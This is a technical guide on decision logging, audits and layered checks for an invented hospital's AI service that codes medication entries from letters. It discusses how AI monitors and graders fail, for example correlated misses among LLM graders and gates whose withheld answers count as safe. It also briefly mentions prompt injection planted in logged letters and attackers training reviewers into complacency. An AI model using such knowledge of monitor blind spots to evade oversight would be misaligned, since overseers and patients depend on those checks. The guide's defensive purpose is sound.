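| Message | Number | Hash | Number after tampering | Hash after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model proposes once a day | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
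| Reviewer changes it to twice a day | 305 | 189 | 640 | 524 |
| Service saves the entry | 268 | 591 | 268 | 936 |

The original second hash comes from 7 × 412 + 305 = 3,189, and the third from 7 × 189 + 268 = 1,591. If the insider changes only the message, the stored 189 no longer matches the 524 that an auditor computes. Deleting the second message also breaks the chain, because the third hash would then have to be 152.

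A careful insider who altered an entry would recompute every later hash, so the chain would still be consistent. Removing the last few messages is even easier, because no hashes need to be recomputed.

To detect altered or missing messages, the hospital sends the latest hash and the number of messages to someone outside the IT department's control, such as an external auditor. If the auditor has a record of three messages and a final hash of 591, a chain that ends in 936 or has only two messages is evidence of tampering. The hash is meaningless without the log, so the auditor needs no patient data. If the hospital sends these values every hour, an insider has at most an hour to alter a message unnoticed.

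These protections show only whether the log has changed since the last deposit. They can't show that a message was true when the service wrote it, that the reviewer read the letter, or that the proposed drug was right for the patient. A broken chain also doesn't identify who broke it.

A chain also cannot reveal a model call that the service never logged. If the hospital rents its model, it can look for unlogged calls by comparing the number of start messages with the number of calls on the provider's bill. A bill for 4,120 calls on a day with 4,000 start messages would mean that some software is calling the model without logging it.

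### References instead of copies

The log needs enough detail to reconstruct a decision, but someone can steal or misuse every extra copy of a letter. Storage space is a smaller concern for this service. If each record contains 20 kilobytes of text, 4,000 records a day take up 80 megabytes, or about 29 gigabytes a year.

MedLog recommends storing references to clinical data where possible. In its pilot in a Swiss intensive care unit, each record pointed to cells in the hospital's database. This works for the cardiologist's letter, which stays unchanged in the document archive, but it works badly for an allergy list, because anyone who follows the reference a year later will find the current list. A hash would show that the list had changed but couldn't restore the old one. The hospital should therefore copy the few values that its checks used into the log, or keep earlier versions of the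 list.

References also let the hospital delete a letter without breaking the hash chain. The chained message contains only the letter's hash, so the hospital can still verify the rest of the log after deleting the text, which it couldn't do if the message contained the whole letter.

Hashing doesn't hide short values, however. People alive today have only about 40,000 possible dates of birth, so a thief could hash each one and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the hospital stores that value separately and deletes it when it deletes the text.

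### Who can read the log, and for how long

Most people who use the log don't need patients' names or letters. Engineers can look for faults using versions, scores and check results, and an investigator can open the text for one named case. The hospital should also log each time someone opens the text.

The record of reviewers' actions is sensitive as well. If managers use it to rank reviewers by speed, reviewers have a reason to approve entries without reading them. MedLog recommends involving clinicians in deciding which events to review and how to interpret them.

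The hospital could store less text by keeping the inputs for every referred letter but only a random 5% of the others. In the earlier example, the service released 1,700 letters a day without review, of which 17 had a wrong entry. The sample would contain 85 of the released letters a day, or almost 600 a week, which is enough for a useful estimate of the error rate. But it would include only about one of each day's 17 errors, and the hospital would not have the input if a patient complained about one of the others.

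MedLog's designers acknowledge that keeping text only for cases that look risky favours those someone already recognises as unusual, and can miss failures that develop slowly in routine work.

Tiered retention suits the letter service better. The hospital could keep the full text of every case for 18 months, and the identifiers, versions, check results and reviewers' actions for several years. Six months would be too short because some errors, such as the wrong reason given for bisoprolol, may not be found until a year later.

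A log with full text would hold about 730,000 letters after a year, which would make it an attractive target. Storing references instead of full text reduces what a thief gets, but the outputs alone reveal patients' diagnoses and drugs. MedLog's designers also warn that large collections of inputs and outputs could help an attacker imitate a proprietary model or work out whose data was used to train it.

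Someone planning to submit forged letters could learn from the log which wordings passed the checks and how close their scores came to the threshold. Encryption, separate storage and short retention of full text limit the damage. The hospital should also treat logged letters as untrusted if it uses another model to search the log, because any instruction planted in a letter remains in the logged text.

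### What US law requires

The main US rule on audit logging is in the security regulations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (eCFR) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in every information system that contains or uses electronic protected health information. The rule applies to covered entities (health insurers, clearing houses and most healthcare providers) and their business associates (companies that handle patient data for them).

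A US hospital running the letter service would therefore have to log activity in it, and so would a vendor hosting it. The same goes for an AI scribe or a tool that drafts replies to patients. The rule applies whether or not the software counts as a medical device, but it generally doesn't cover a chatbot that a patient uses privately.

The section dates from 2003 and was last amended in 2013. It doesn't mention AI, list the fields a log should contain or set a period for keeping one. An ordinary audit log could satisfy it without recording the model's version or the result of any check.

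Other parts of the regulations apply to the decision log because it contains patient data. The hospital must limit access to authorised people and programs, give each user a unique identifier, and protect the data from improper alteration or destruction. An electronic mechanism for detecting alterations, such as a hash chain, is "addressable", which means the hospital must use one if it is reasonable and appropriate, and otherwise document why it isn't. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* also reproduces a requirement to review audit logs and access reports regularly.

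### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in use.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so developers of clinical systems have to decide which events to log for the article's purposes. A log like MedLog's would be a reasonable way to meet the logging duty, but the article doesn't require that format, hash chains or a separate custodian.

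Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, such as a hospital that uses the system. Both articles require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, but other laws, particularly on data protection, can override these requirements. A hospital whose vendor holds the log should therefore secure access to it by contract.

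None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The clearest clinical example is software that triages emergency patients.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, including medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, from an Irish law firm, says that this date applies to most AI-enabled medical devices and diagnostic tests.

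In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from these requirements unless it later adopted specific rules, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to keep devices within the Act's full scope, according to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. However, the final regulation lets the Commission limit individual requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the details for devices could still change.

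Whether the letter service would be high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Software that only files letters or assigns codes for statistics is probably not a medical device, but a service that proposes medication entries for doctors to rely on in treatment could well be one.

| Clinical system | HIPAA audit rule | EU logging duties |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Yes | Probably not |
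| Software that advises on diagnosis or treatment | Yes | Usually, from August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |
| The invented letter service | Yes | Depends on its intended purpose |

The HIPAA column assumes that a US healthcare provider or its contractor runs the system. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the relevant date, the EU AI Act applies only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

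## Finding failures in the log afterwards

A hospital can use its decision log to reconstruct reported incidents, audit a sample of cases that nobody has complained about, and watch for changes over weeks or months. It needs all three because complaints reveal only the errors that someone notices, and an audit can easily miss a fault that affects a single clinic.

### Tracing one wrong entry to its cause

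According to The Next Web, the watchdog Healthwatch England has warned that patients are often the ones who notice errors in AI scribes' notes. Nolan reports that the false diabetes diagnosis in the London case came to light when a nurse questioned it at a routine blood test and went through the record with the patient.

Suppose a pharmacist calls the invented hospital on 22 June about the cardiologist's patient. Her medication list includes amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, so her family doctor has prescribed it, and now her ankles are swelling. She says that another hospital tried the drug during a short stay in May and stopped it for the same reason. The entry came from that hospital's discharge letter. An investigator works backwards through the log:

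1. The outcome message for the saved entry gives the run ID. The service released the entry without review because it passed every check and had a confidence of 0.981, above the threshold of 0.975.
2. The second model call received a form that listed amlodipine as a current drug. It copied the form correctly, so the error began earlier.
3. The first call received a text with seven drugs in a single list. Nothing in the text marked amlodipine as stopped.
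4. The scan in the document archive shows the drugs under two headings, "Continue" and "Stopped", in white letters on a grey bar. The software that turns scans into text lost both headings.

To confirm the cause, the investigator reruns the logged prompt ten times with the headings and ten times without. The model lists amlodipine as current in every run without the headings and in none with them.

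Establishing what the wrong entry led to is harder. Noori and colleagues warn that a clinician may see an AI system's recommendation but act for unrelated reasons, and suggest recording how strong the evidence is for each link between an output and an outcome. The family doctor may have prescribed amlodipine because it was on the list, or because the patient's blood pressure was high. The ordinary audit log can show whether the doctor opened the list first, but the hospital would have to ask the doctor to be sure of the reason.

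### Finding the other patients

The investigator should search for letters with the same cause, not the same drug. The other hospital introduced its new template on 2 March, and the log lists 640 letters from it since then. A text search can't find headings that are missing from the text, so staff have to look at the scans, which takes about 11 hours at one minute each. Suppose they find 90 letters, each about a different patient, with a stopped drug that the service proposed as current:

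| What happened to the entry | Letters |
|---|---|
| The service released it without review | 66 |
| A reviewer corrected it | 15 |
| A reviewer accepted it | 9 |

The records of 75 patients list a drug that a doctor had stopped. A clinician should first check the records that list the most dangerous drugs and those of patients who have already collected a prescription.

After correcting the 75 records, staff should search later letters about these patients for the same drugs, because other doctors may have copied the entries into their own letters. If one of those letters reaches the service, the drug could return to the record. Until the software can read the headings, the service should send every letter that uses the template to a reviewer.

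### What the four MedLog pilots recorded

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog with four AI systems, but only the one in San Diego was a language model.

| Site | Purpose of the model | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predict worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answer questions for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
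| New York | Predict missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) describes the protocol as validated across these pilots. The pilots show that hospitals can run such a log and use it to find real faults, but none tested whether it reveals more faults than a hospital's existing monitoring would.

The San Diego system uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer questions about patients' notes. It needed the model for only 48 of the 60 patients. The model generated seven answers each time, and the system used the majority answer. Noori and colleagues measured agreement as the share of answer pairs that matched. If one answer differs from the other six, 15 of the 21 pairs match, so agreement is 71%.

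Mean agreement was 95.4%, and all answers matched for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. Agreement was highest for facts that the notes state directly, such as pregnancy (100%) or refusal of treatment (98.9%). It was lower for questions that required interpretation, such as whether the patient had severe sepsis (88.4%) or an infection (86.4%).

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Repeated runs can agree perfectly because the model makes the same misreading each time. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test of the San Diego system, using a different model. The system went through 100 cases three times, classifying each as pass, fail or outside the measure. Its classifications were identical in all three runs but matched those of human staff in only 90 cases.

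A physician reviewed the ten mismatches and attributed four to human mistakes. In the other six, the system was apparently wrong all three times. In one case, the model confused palliative radiotherapy with a decision to give comfort care only. The researchers had also reduced the randomness of the model's answers to make them more repeatable, but this doesn't correct a misreading.

The best evidence on the accuracy of the Llama version comes from a trial with 301 patients. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert reviewers agreed with the system in 92% of cases. This may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the reviewers checked the system's decisions instead of classifying the cases independently. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the 95.4%, which is an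 average over individual questions.

To find out how many entries are wrong, the invented hospital needs people to compare them with the letters.

### What offline testing missed in Bern

The Bern system, BEACON, recalculates each intensive care patient's risk of organ failure every five minutes. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. These patients' average predicted risk was 0.18 when their last laboratory measurement was under 2 hours old, but only 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Doctors tend to order more tests for patients they are worried about, and the model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign of danger. A clinician could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient's condition.

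BEACON's developers had checked for this problem before deployment by altering the test data to simulate measurements at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. However, they had excluded the times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

The log also confirmed clinicians' complaint about alarms just after admission. Of all alarms, 16.5% came in a patient's first hour in intensive care, when physicians are already paying close attention. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same whether or not the patient later developed organ failure. The hospital therefore stopped notifying physicians of first-hour alarms. This seems reasonable, but it hides any correct warnings from that hour, and Noori and colleagues don't report how patients fared after the change. They also don't describe a fix for the outdated laboratory values. Displaying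 the age of the last test next to the score would be a simple first step.

The New York pilot shows how an average can hide a failure. Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model had predicted 31.7%. At other times of day, it predicted too many missed appointments. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so they had almost no effect on the overall results. The model was also less accurate in severe weather, when its AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from about 0.65. Noori and colleagues found this only by combining the log with an archive of weather events. For the same reason, the invented hospital should examine its results by letter template.

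### How many letters to audit

Suppose a fraction f of letters contain a certain kind of error. The chance that a random sample of n letters contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − f)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

| Frequency of error | Letters to audit | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
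| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

The same arithmetic gave the earlier limit of 0.5% for 600 entries without an error. In general, if n letters contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" as a standard way to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug trial.

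For small samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact upper limit on the error rate when n cases contain no errors, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. In the 2024 San Diego test, the physician also checked nine randomly chosen cases from the 90 in which the system and human staff agreed, and found no errors. With nine cases, the error rate could still be as high as 28%. US rules require San Diego's health system to report only 20 sepsis cases a month, so collecting 3,000 would take more than 12 years.

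These sample sizes assume that auditors notice every error. If they catch only a third, as in the simulation with primary care physicians, they need about 9,000 letters instead of 3,000 to find a one-in-a-thousand error. Auditors should therefore read each letter before they see the model's entries. The hospital should also spread its sample over many days, because a fault in one template may affect 50 letters on Monday and none on Tuesday.

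A language model can extend an audit to more documents than people could read. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026) used 1,876 summaries graded by clinicians to train models, which then graded 107,000. The models' F1 scores were 87% to 95%, which is good enough to track common faults. Rare errors are harder to find because false alarms can outnumber them. If 17 of 1,700 released letters contain errors and a grading model flags 5% of the good ones, it raises about 84 false alarms and finds at most 17 faulty letters.

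### Why auditing only referred letters misleads

Referred letters are convenient to audit because a reviewer has already read them, but they are not typical, since the service chose them because they looked doubtful. In the earlier example, 83 of the 300 referred letters contained an error, compared with 17 of the 1,700 released ones. Auditing only the referred letters would give an error rate of 28%, when the true rate across all 2,000 letters is 5%.

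Auditing only referrals would also miss the errors that matter most to the audit. The amlodipine entry had a high confidence score and passed every check, and most letters with the same fault never reached a reviewer. A hospital could therefore conclude that nearly all its drug errors are misread doses, and never learn that it is adding stopped drugs to patients' records.

The Ho Chi Minh City log has a similar gap. The system created a record only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus exceeded 50%, so the log cannot show how often the model gave a low probability to a patient who was getting worse. The log did show that alerts remained frequent while patients were recovering, possibly because the training data contained few recovering patients.

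To correct this bias, the hospital can audit a random sample of released letters and weight the results. Suppose it samples 5% of them, or 595 a week, and finds 6 errors. Each sampled letter represents 20 released letters, so the hospital estimates 120 errors among all released letters. Adding the week's 581 errors in referred letters gives 701 errors in 14,000 letters, or 5%. Without the weights, the hospital would count 587 errors in 2,695 audited letters and get 22%. *Validation of a software application using electronic health records for automatic detection* tests software that detects sepsis and uses weighted estimates for the same reason.

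The estimate for released letters is still uncertain, because 6 errors in 595 letters are compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.2%. For referred letters, the hospital can't rely on counting reviewers' corrections, because reviewers miss some errors. It could instead have an auditor check a random tenth of those letters and multiply the number of errors found by ten to estimate the total.

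### Watching for change over time

A hospital that checks each week's error rate separately may overlook a small but lasting increase. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the increases:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the value for period i, μ₀ is its normal average and C₀ is zero. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the test alerts when C exceeds the limit h. In Bern, k was half a standard deviation and h was four standard deviations.

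Suppose the hypothetical hospital's reviewers normally change 20 of every 1,000 medication entries they review, with a weekly standard deviation of 4. Then k is 2 and h is 16. Each week, the hospital takes the number of changes per 1,000 entries, subtracts 22 (the normal 20 plus k), and adds the result to a running sum that cannot fall below zero.

| Week | Changes per 1,000 entries | Sum |
|---|---|---|
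| 1 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 3 |
| 4 | 27 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 10 |
| 6 | 28 | 16 |
| 7 | 26 | 20 (alert) |

No single week is more than two standard deviations above the average, but five high weeks in a row trigger the alert.

Noori and colleagues used the test to track the gap between BEACON's AUROC for men and for women over 18-day periods. In early February 2026, the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.311 and the sum rose to 0.231, just above the limit of 0.225. It then fell, so they concluded the alert probably reflected the small number of patients rather than a lasting change. The pilot included only 64 women, or about 11 per period, and an AUROC based on so few patients can change a lot by chance.

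The baseline was also weak because Noori and colleagues estimated the normal average and standard deviation from only the first two periods. If those two happened to be similar, the standard deviation would be too small and the limit too low. The difference between the sexes still deserves attention, since the AUROC for circulatory failure across the whole pilot was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men.

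Even with a reliable baseline and normally distributed values, these settings give a false alert about once every 340 periods on average. A hospital that runs a separate weekly test for each of 50 clinics should therefore expect a false alert about every seven weeks. Someone should read the letters that led to an alert before changing the model or its thresholds.

Monitoring inputs can reveal a change before anyone knows whether it has caused errors. Noori and colleagues describe a case, separate from the four pilots, at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test, and by the middle of the year Clalit's monitoring had detected a shift in the results. The effect on predictions was small. After 18 months without a correction, about 1% of patients would have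 had a risk score that was wrong by more than one percentage point.

The invented hospital could track anomaly scores, failed checks and referrals in the same way. It could also run a fixed set of letters through the service every night. If the answers change, the cause is in the service. If they stay the same while error rates rise, the incoming letters have probably changed.

A fall in the number of entries reviewers correct can be as important as a rise, because the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading carefully. Noori and colleagues also warn that people may improve a measure by changing what they log instead of improving care.

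Tracking drops in the number of stopped drugs recorded could have exposed the amlodipine problem much sooner. The other hospital sent about 40 letters a week, and roughly 14% of them listed a stopped drug. After 2 March, the extraction forms for its letters would have listed none. A week with none would happen by chance only about once in 400 weeks, so the hospital could have investigated after one week instead of waiting 16 weeks for a pharmacist to call.

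## How the four defences affect one another

If three checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, an error gets past all three with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. This is the usual argument for stacking defences. It is too optimistic, because there are usually some errors that none of the checks inspects. Let u be the share of such errors, m the miss rate of each check on the others, and k the number of checks. The share of errors that gets through is

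u + (1 − u) · mᵏ

Suppose three checks work independently and each catches 80% of the kinds of error they inspect for, so that 0.8% of those errors get past all three. If one error in ten is of a kind that no check inspects for, the share of all errors that get through is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7%. Adding a fourth check like the first three lowers this only to 10.1%, while adding one that catches 80% of the errors the others don't inspect for lowers it to 2.7%.

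False alarms add up as well. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of good letters together flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is about 280 of the invented hospital's 1,960 good letters a day. If the same unusual letters trigger all three checks, the total is closer to 5%, but the same few patients face delays every time.

### Checks that miss the same errors

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether the miss rates of combined defences multiply. The test used actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database, rather than clinical text. A set of pattern-matching rules and several language-model graders judged 560 actions that they should have blocked.

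The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the graders missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. On the same assumption, two graders that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. Using graders from different companies helped little.

Yang could not tell whether the graders shared a weakness or some actions were hard for any model. The good result for the rules is also less certain than it looks, because the actions came from the project that developed the rules. On another team's examples, the rules and the graders failed together more often. Still, the invented hospital should not count a second language model as a fully separate layer when the first layer is also a language model.

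Improving one check may not help the combined defences catch more. In Yang's test, extra rules cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught no action that a group of three graders had missed.

### Five gates around five models

The fullest clinical test of a layered system is the August 2026 preprint from Duke University, *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*. Its five gates apply 15 fixed rules to a model's answer, in this order:

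1. The format gate requires a valid "safety card", a form on which the model states what kind of action it proposes, how confident it is and what information is missing.
2. The authority gate stops the model from giving diagnoses or treatment recommendations directly to patients.
3. The completeness gate stops it from recommending treatment when its card lists missing information.
4. The tool gate compares the patient number in any tool call with the patient whose case is open.
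5. The consistency gate compares answers to two versions of a scenario. Removing information, for example, must not make the answer more specific. This gate works only when someone has prepared a second version.

A wrong patient number blocks the answer immediately. For most other violations, the software sends the model instructions for fixing the answer and allows at most two retries before referring the case to a clinician.

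The researchers tested five models on two sets of 200 scenarios, one synthetic and one derived from MIMIC-IV records. The table shows results on the synthetic set with the recommended configuration, which adds structured prompts to guide repairs. The first three columns of figures give the share of answers that reached the user and broke a rule.

| Model | No gates | Gates with referral | Gates without referral | Answers delivered with referral |
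|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

The abstract gives a maximum of 6% with referral, but the highest figure in the main tables is 4.0%. Its range of 0 to 50% without referral holds only for each model's best configuration. Qwen's rate without referral was 82% when the gates blocked answers without trying to repair them.

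In the runs "with referral", the software replaced withheld answers with a fixed message, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, and counted the message as safe. No clinician reviewed the withheld answers. In the runs "without referral", the software delivered the model's original answer even if a gate had blocked it. The two columns therefore mostly compare failing closed with failing open, and the low rates in the "with referral" column leave out any errors that a real reviewer would miss.

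In Yang's results, one grader often returned a request for human review instead of a verdict. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not.

### Repairs and withheld answers

The Duke preprint attributes the differences between models largely to repair conversion, the share of repair attempts after which the answer passes every rule and the software releases it. With plain repair prompts on the synthetic set, Sonnet 4.5 converted 21 of 22 attempts and Qwen 5 of 103. Qwen often produced a malformed safety card, and the repair step needs a readable one.

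Conversion is not the only factor. Llama 8B also converted 21 of 22 attempts, yet about 35% of its answers broke a rule when there was no referral. The gates had blocked 69 of its 200 answers without attempting a repair. Only a wrong patient number triggers such a block, so this model apparently had a serious problem with patient identity that repair prompts could not fix.

The researchers also trained a grader to predict which answers were unsafe, so that the software could route them before any repair. The grader added nothing once the structured prompts were in place. Its score was another that was well calibrated but ranked answers too poorly to be useful. The calibration error was only 0.023, but the AUROC was 0.632, below the target of 0.70.

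The main drawback of the gates was that they withheld answers. If the hypothetical hospital withheld entries at Qwen's rate, staff would have to handle 970 of its 2,000 daily letters, which would take about 32 hours at two minutes each. At Sonnet's rate, they would have to handle 30 letters, which would take one hour. The violation rates of 2.5% and 0.0% don't show this difference in workload.

The 2,935-scenario test shows the same pattern. Neither Llama 70B nor Llama 8B had any violations with referral, but the software delivered 98% of Llama 70B's answers and only about 36% of Llama 8B's.

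### What a physician found in the approved answers

An emergency physician who didn't know the gates' decisions rated 5 of 30 approved answers as potentially harmful (17%, 95% confidence interval 7% to 34%) and 2 of those 5 as catastrophic. The errors included misread laboratory results, a missed neurological emergency and an inappropriate drug. These errors are part of u in the formula, because no gate checks clinical reasoning.

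The physician also reviewed 20 cases in which the gates had withheld the answer, but saw only the fixed message that had replaced it. The physician naturally found that this message was harmless and lacked critical information. The review therefore doesn't show how many of the withheld answers were good.

The 17% is very uncertain because it comes from one reviewer and 30 answers, but it is still more informative than a violation rate that depends on the gates' own rules. Using a separate measure helps with this problem. Abdullah and colleagues trained a model with one safety scorer, which rated 90.8% of the model's answers as free of violations. The figure was 86.4% when measured with a rule engine that was not used in training.

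### Masking can hide doubt from the referral rule

Masking inflates the model's confidence, which can stop the software from referring a doubtful code for review. Suppose that after "I48." the model gives 0.600 to the invalid "7", 0.395 to "9" and 0.005 to "1". Masking removes the "7" and raises the probability of "9" to 0.395/0.400, or 0.988. This is above the hospital's release threshold of 0.975, so the code enters the record without review. With the original probability of 0.395, it would go to a reviewer.

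Constraints affect confidence in different ways, so a fixed correction cannot replace the original probabilities. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), a study of software recommendations, found that constraints consistently lowered entropy, which makes the output look more certain. But in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, token probabilities under constraints fell from about 0.8 at the start of long outputs to 0.35 at later positions.

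Masking can also reduce referrals by making the model less likely to answer that nothing fits. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small models 200 requests, each with a list of ten unsuitable software tools, so the right answer was always "None". The models answered in English and Korean, first freely and then under a constraint that allowed only a tool's name or "None" on a single line.

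The constraint clearly reduced the rate of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not clearly increase it in any. Some of the loss came from the one-line limit rather than masking. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

Lee also measured how much probability the model had placed on forbidden tokens. This share strongly predicted harm from the constraint, but only when it was above about one half. The rule in the earlier example of the two branches, which refers a code only when masking removes 90% of the probability, may therefore be too lax. The invented hospital could start at 50%, which would catch the I48.9 above, and adjust the limit using letters that its coders have marked.

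### Filtering letters changes what a score means

A confidence score is calibrated for a particular mix of letters, and every check that filters letters before they reach the model changes that mix. Suppose coders calibrated the score on letters that had passed the anomaly check, and 98% of the entries with a score of 0.98 were right. The hospital then relaxes the anomaly check to reduce false alarms. For every 1,000 entries with that score from ordinary letters, there are now 60 from unusual ones, of which 80% are right, so the overall share that are right falls to about 97%.

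Accuracy across all 1,060 entries is 97%, which is below the release threshold, but the software still reports 0.98. More than a third of the wrong entries (12 of 32) come from the unusual letters. A change meant to save reviewers' time at intake has made the release rule less safe, although the model and the threshold are the same. Tightening the anomaly check has the opposite effect. The remaining letters are easier than the score implies, so reviewers see some entries unnecessarily.

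*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) points out that the guarantee of conformal prediction has the same weakness. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the solution is to calibrate on cases that remain exchangeable with the new one after the selection. This is easy for a fixed check that judges each letter separately. The hospital runs its marked letters through the same check, drops those that fail and calibrates on the rest. It has to repeat this whenever the check changes.

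### More referrals can mean more errors

A lower release rate gives reviewers more work, even though it looks safer. In the earlier example, with 300 referrals and a catch rate of 80%, 34 wrong entries reached the record.

Suppose a stricter threshold doubles the referrals to 600 and they contain 92 of the day's 100 errors. If the extra work reduces the reviewers' catch rate to 50%, they miss 46 of them. Together with the 8 errors that the service releases without referral, 54 wrong entries reach the record. The stricter threshold reduces errors only if the catch rate stays above about 72%.

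The drop to 50% is an assumption. The hospital can measure its own by planting known errors on both busy and quiet days.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, suggest using reviewers' behaviour to adjust the checks. ClinGuard, from the same Duke group as the five gates, is a design for checking an AI agent's actions, such as sending a patient's papers to a nursing facility, before they take effect. If clinicians override a check more often than a set limit, staff test a new threshold in shadow mode, in which the software records what it would have done but changes nothing. The threshold goes live only after clinicians have reviewed the results. This is sensible, but ClinGuard has not yet run in live care, so its effect on reviewers' workload is unknown.

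### When reviewers' corrections set the threshold

A hospital that keeps a decision log will want to use it to adjust thresholds, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose the invented hospital is considering whether to release entries with scores between 0.950 and 0.975. The log contains 1,000 reviewed entries in that range, and 40 of them are wrong.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Errors corrected | Accuracy according to the log | True accuracy |
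|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| One third | 13 | 98.7% | 96.0% |

The entries look slightly too inaccurate to release when reviewers are careful, but safe when reviewers are tired. If reviewers are tired, software that treats every accepted entry as correct would lower the threshold and stop referring these entries, even though 4% are wrong.

An attacker could exploit the same loop by sending many harmless letters that the model flags as doubtful. This could teach reviewers to accept everything and so lower the threshold before the attacker sends a forged letter.

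The hospital should therefore set thresholds using a sample of both released and referred entries that coders have marked without seeing the model's version. It could also adapt the rules for automatic changes in Wu and colleagues' ClinGuard, which let the software restrict its own actions when monitoring detects a problem but require a review before any new threshold takes effect. This hospital would need to limit even automatic tightening, since it could double the reviewers' queue overnight.

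### The order of the checks

Checks that need only the letter and the patient record should run before the model does, so that a letter filed under the wrong patient is stopped without calling the model and its contents don't reach any later step. After the model has answered, fixed rules should run before a second model grades the entry, as in the CLEAR-Med design.

Rules add too little delay to justify leaving them out. In a laboratory test of ClinGuard with 32 simultaneous users, the model took a median of 26.8 seconds per case, the rule check 13 milliseconds and the log entry 9 milliseconds.

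More importantly, later checks depend on earlier ones. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) kept a set of clinical guideline rules fixed and removed, one at a time, the steps that prepared their inputs. It concluded that fixed rules need accurate inputs to produce reliable decisions. In the invented hospital, the allergy check can only examine drugs that the extraction step finds. If that step misses the amoxicillin in the urgent care clinic's letter, the allergy check passes and its result in the log looks like evidence of safety. The log should therefore distinguish "no conflict found" from "no drug to check".

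Designers also have to decide whether the software should stop at the first failed check. In the Duke preprint, the remaining gates still run after a malformed safety card, so that the repair prompt can list every violation at once. Running them all also makes the log more complete, because a skipped check leaves no record of how it would have handled the letter. The software should stop at an identity mismatch, however, because every further step would combine one patient's letter with another patient's record.

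### Failing closed without stopping care

Withholding a doubtful entry protects the record but can harm the patient. If the service holds a letter for three days and the family doctor does not learn that a drug should be stopped, the patient may keep taking it. The hospital should make the original letter readable in the record as soon as its identity check passes, labelled as not yet coded. Doctors can then read it even if a later check delays the coded entry.

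The hospital can also fail closed one field at a time. For example, it can withhold a doubtful dose and still release a diagnosis that has passed every check.

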